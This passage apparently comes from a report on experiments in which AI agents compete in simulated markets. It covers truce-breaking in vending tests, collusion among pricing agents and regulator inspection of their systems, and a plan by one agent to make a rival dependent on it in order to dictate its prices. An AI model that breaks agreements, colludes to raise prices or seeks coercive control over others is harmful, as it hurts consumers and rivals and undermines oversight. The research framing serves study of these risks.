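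TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, the GPT model Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. According to TechFeed, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi with $3,200. Kimi broke the fewest truces and finished with the least money, but with only three competitors this could easily be a coincidence.

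Regulators could also stop collusion without breaking up any company. When Deshpande and Jacobson made just the largest few firms each choose the output that was best for itself, given what the others produced, prices returned to the competitive level. To do this in a real economy, a regulator would need to be able to inspect and control the largest factions' pricing systems. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites work by Syrnikov and colleagues in which collusion fell only under strict enforcement.

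### What profits could buy

The experiments provide the most evidence about how competitors set prices and choose partners, because their agents could make those decisions. There is much less evidence about whether a lead compounds, which depends on what a successful agent can do with its profits.

| Experiment | Competitors | Length | What earnings could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Work | 10 in the language-model runs | 100 rounds | Nothing; training cost time, not money |
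| *Agent Bazaar*, price wars | 5 | 365 days | More stock |
| *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* | 2 or 5 | Repeated rounds | Lower costs for one round |
| Town economy | 100 | 2 to 26 weeks | Goods and labour |
| *AI Agent Economics* | 6 | 25 days | More time in the world |

The Cournot experiment comes closest to including investment, but a firm could invest at most a fifth of its original profit. The benefit lasted only one round, so a leader had to pay for its advantage again each round and could not build on it. *Market-Bench* (2026) notes that earlier simulations of AI societies rarely included even limited funds or bankruptcy.

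None of these studies reports one competitor buying another. The closest case to a takeover was in the vending tests, where Fable 5 planned to make a competitor a wholesale customer dependent on it for stock, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The competitor would have kept its machine and its bank account.

A more informative version of AI-Work would let agents spend their income on capacity. The agent with 15 percent of income could then run more copies than its rivals in the next round, and researchers could see whether its share kept rising or leveled off as the best jobs ran out. They could also let new agents enter and let owners sell. Such a market might still support many specialists if it had 64 types of task. Limiting it to one type would directly test whether replication turns a small lead into a monopoly.
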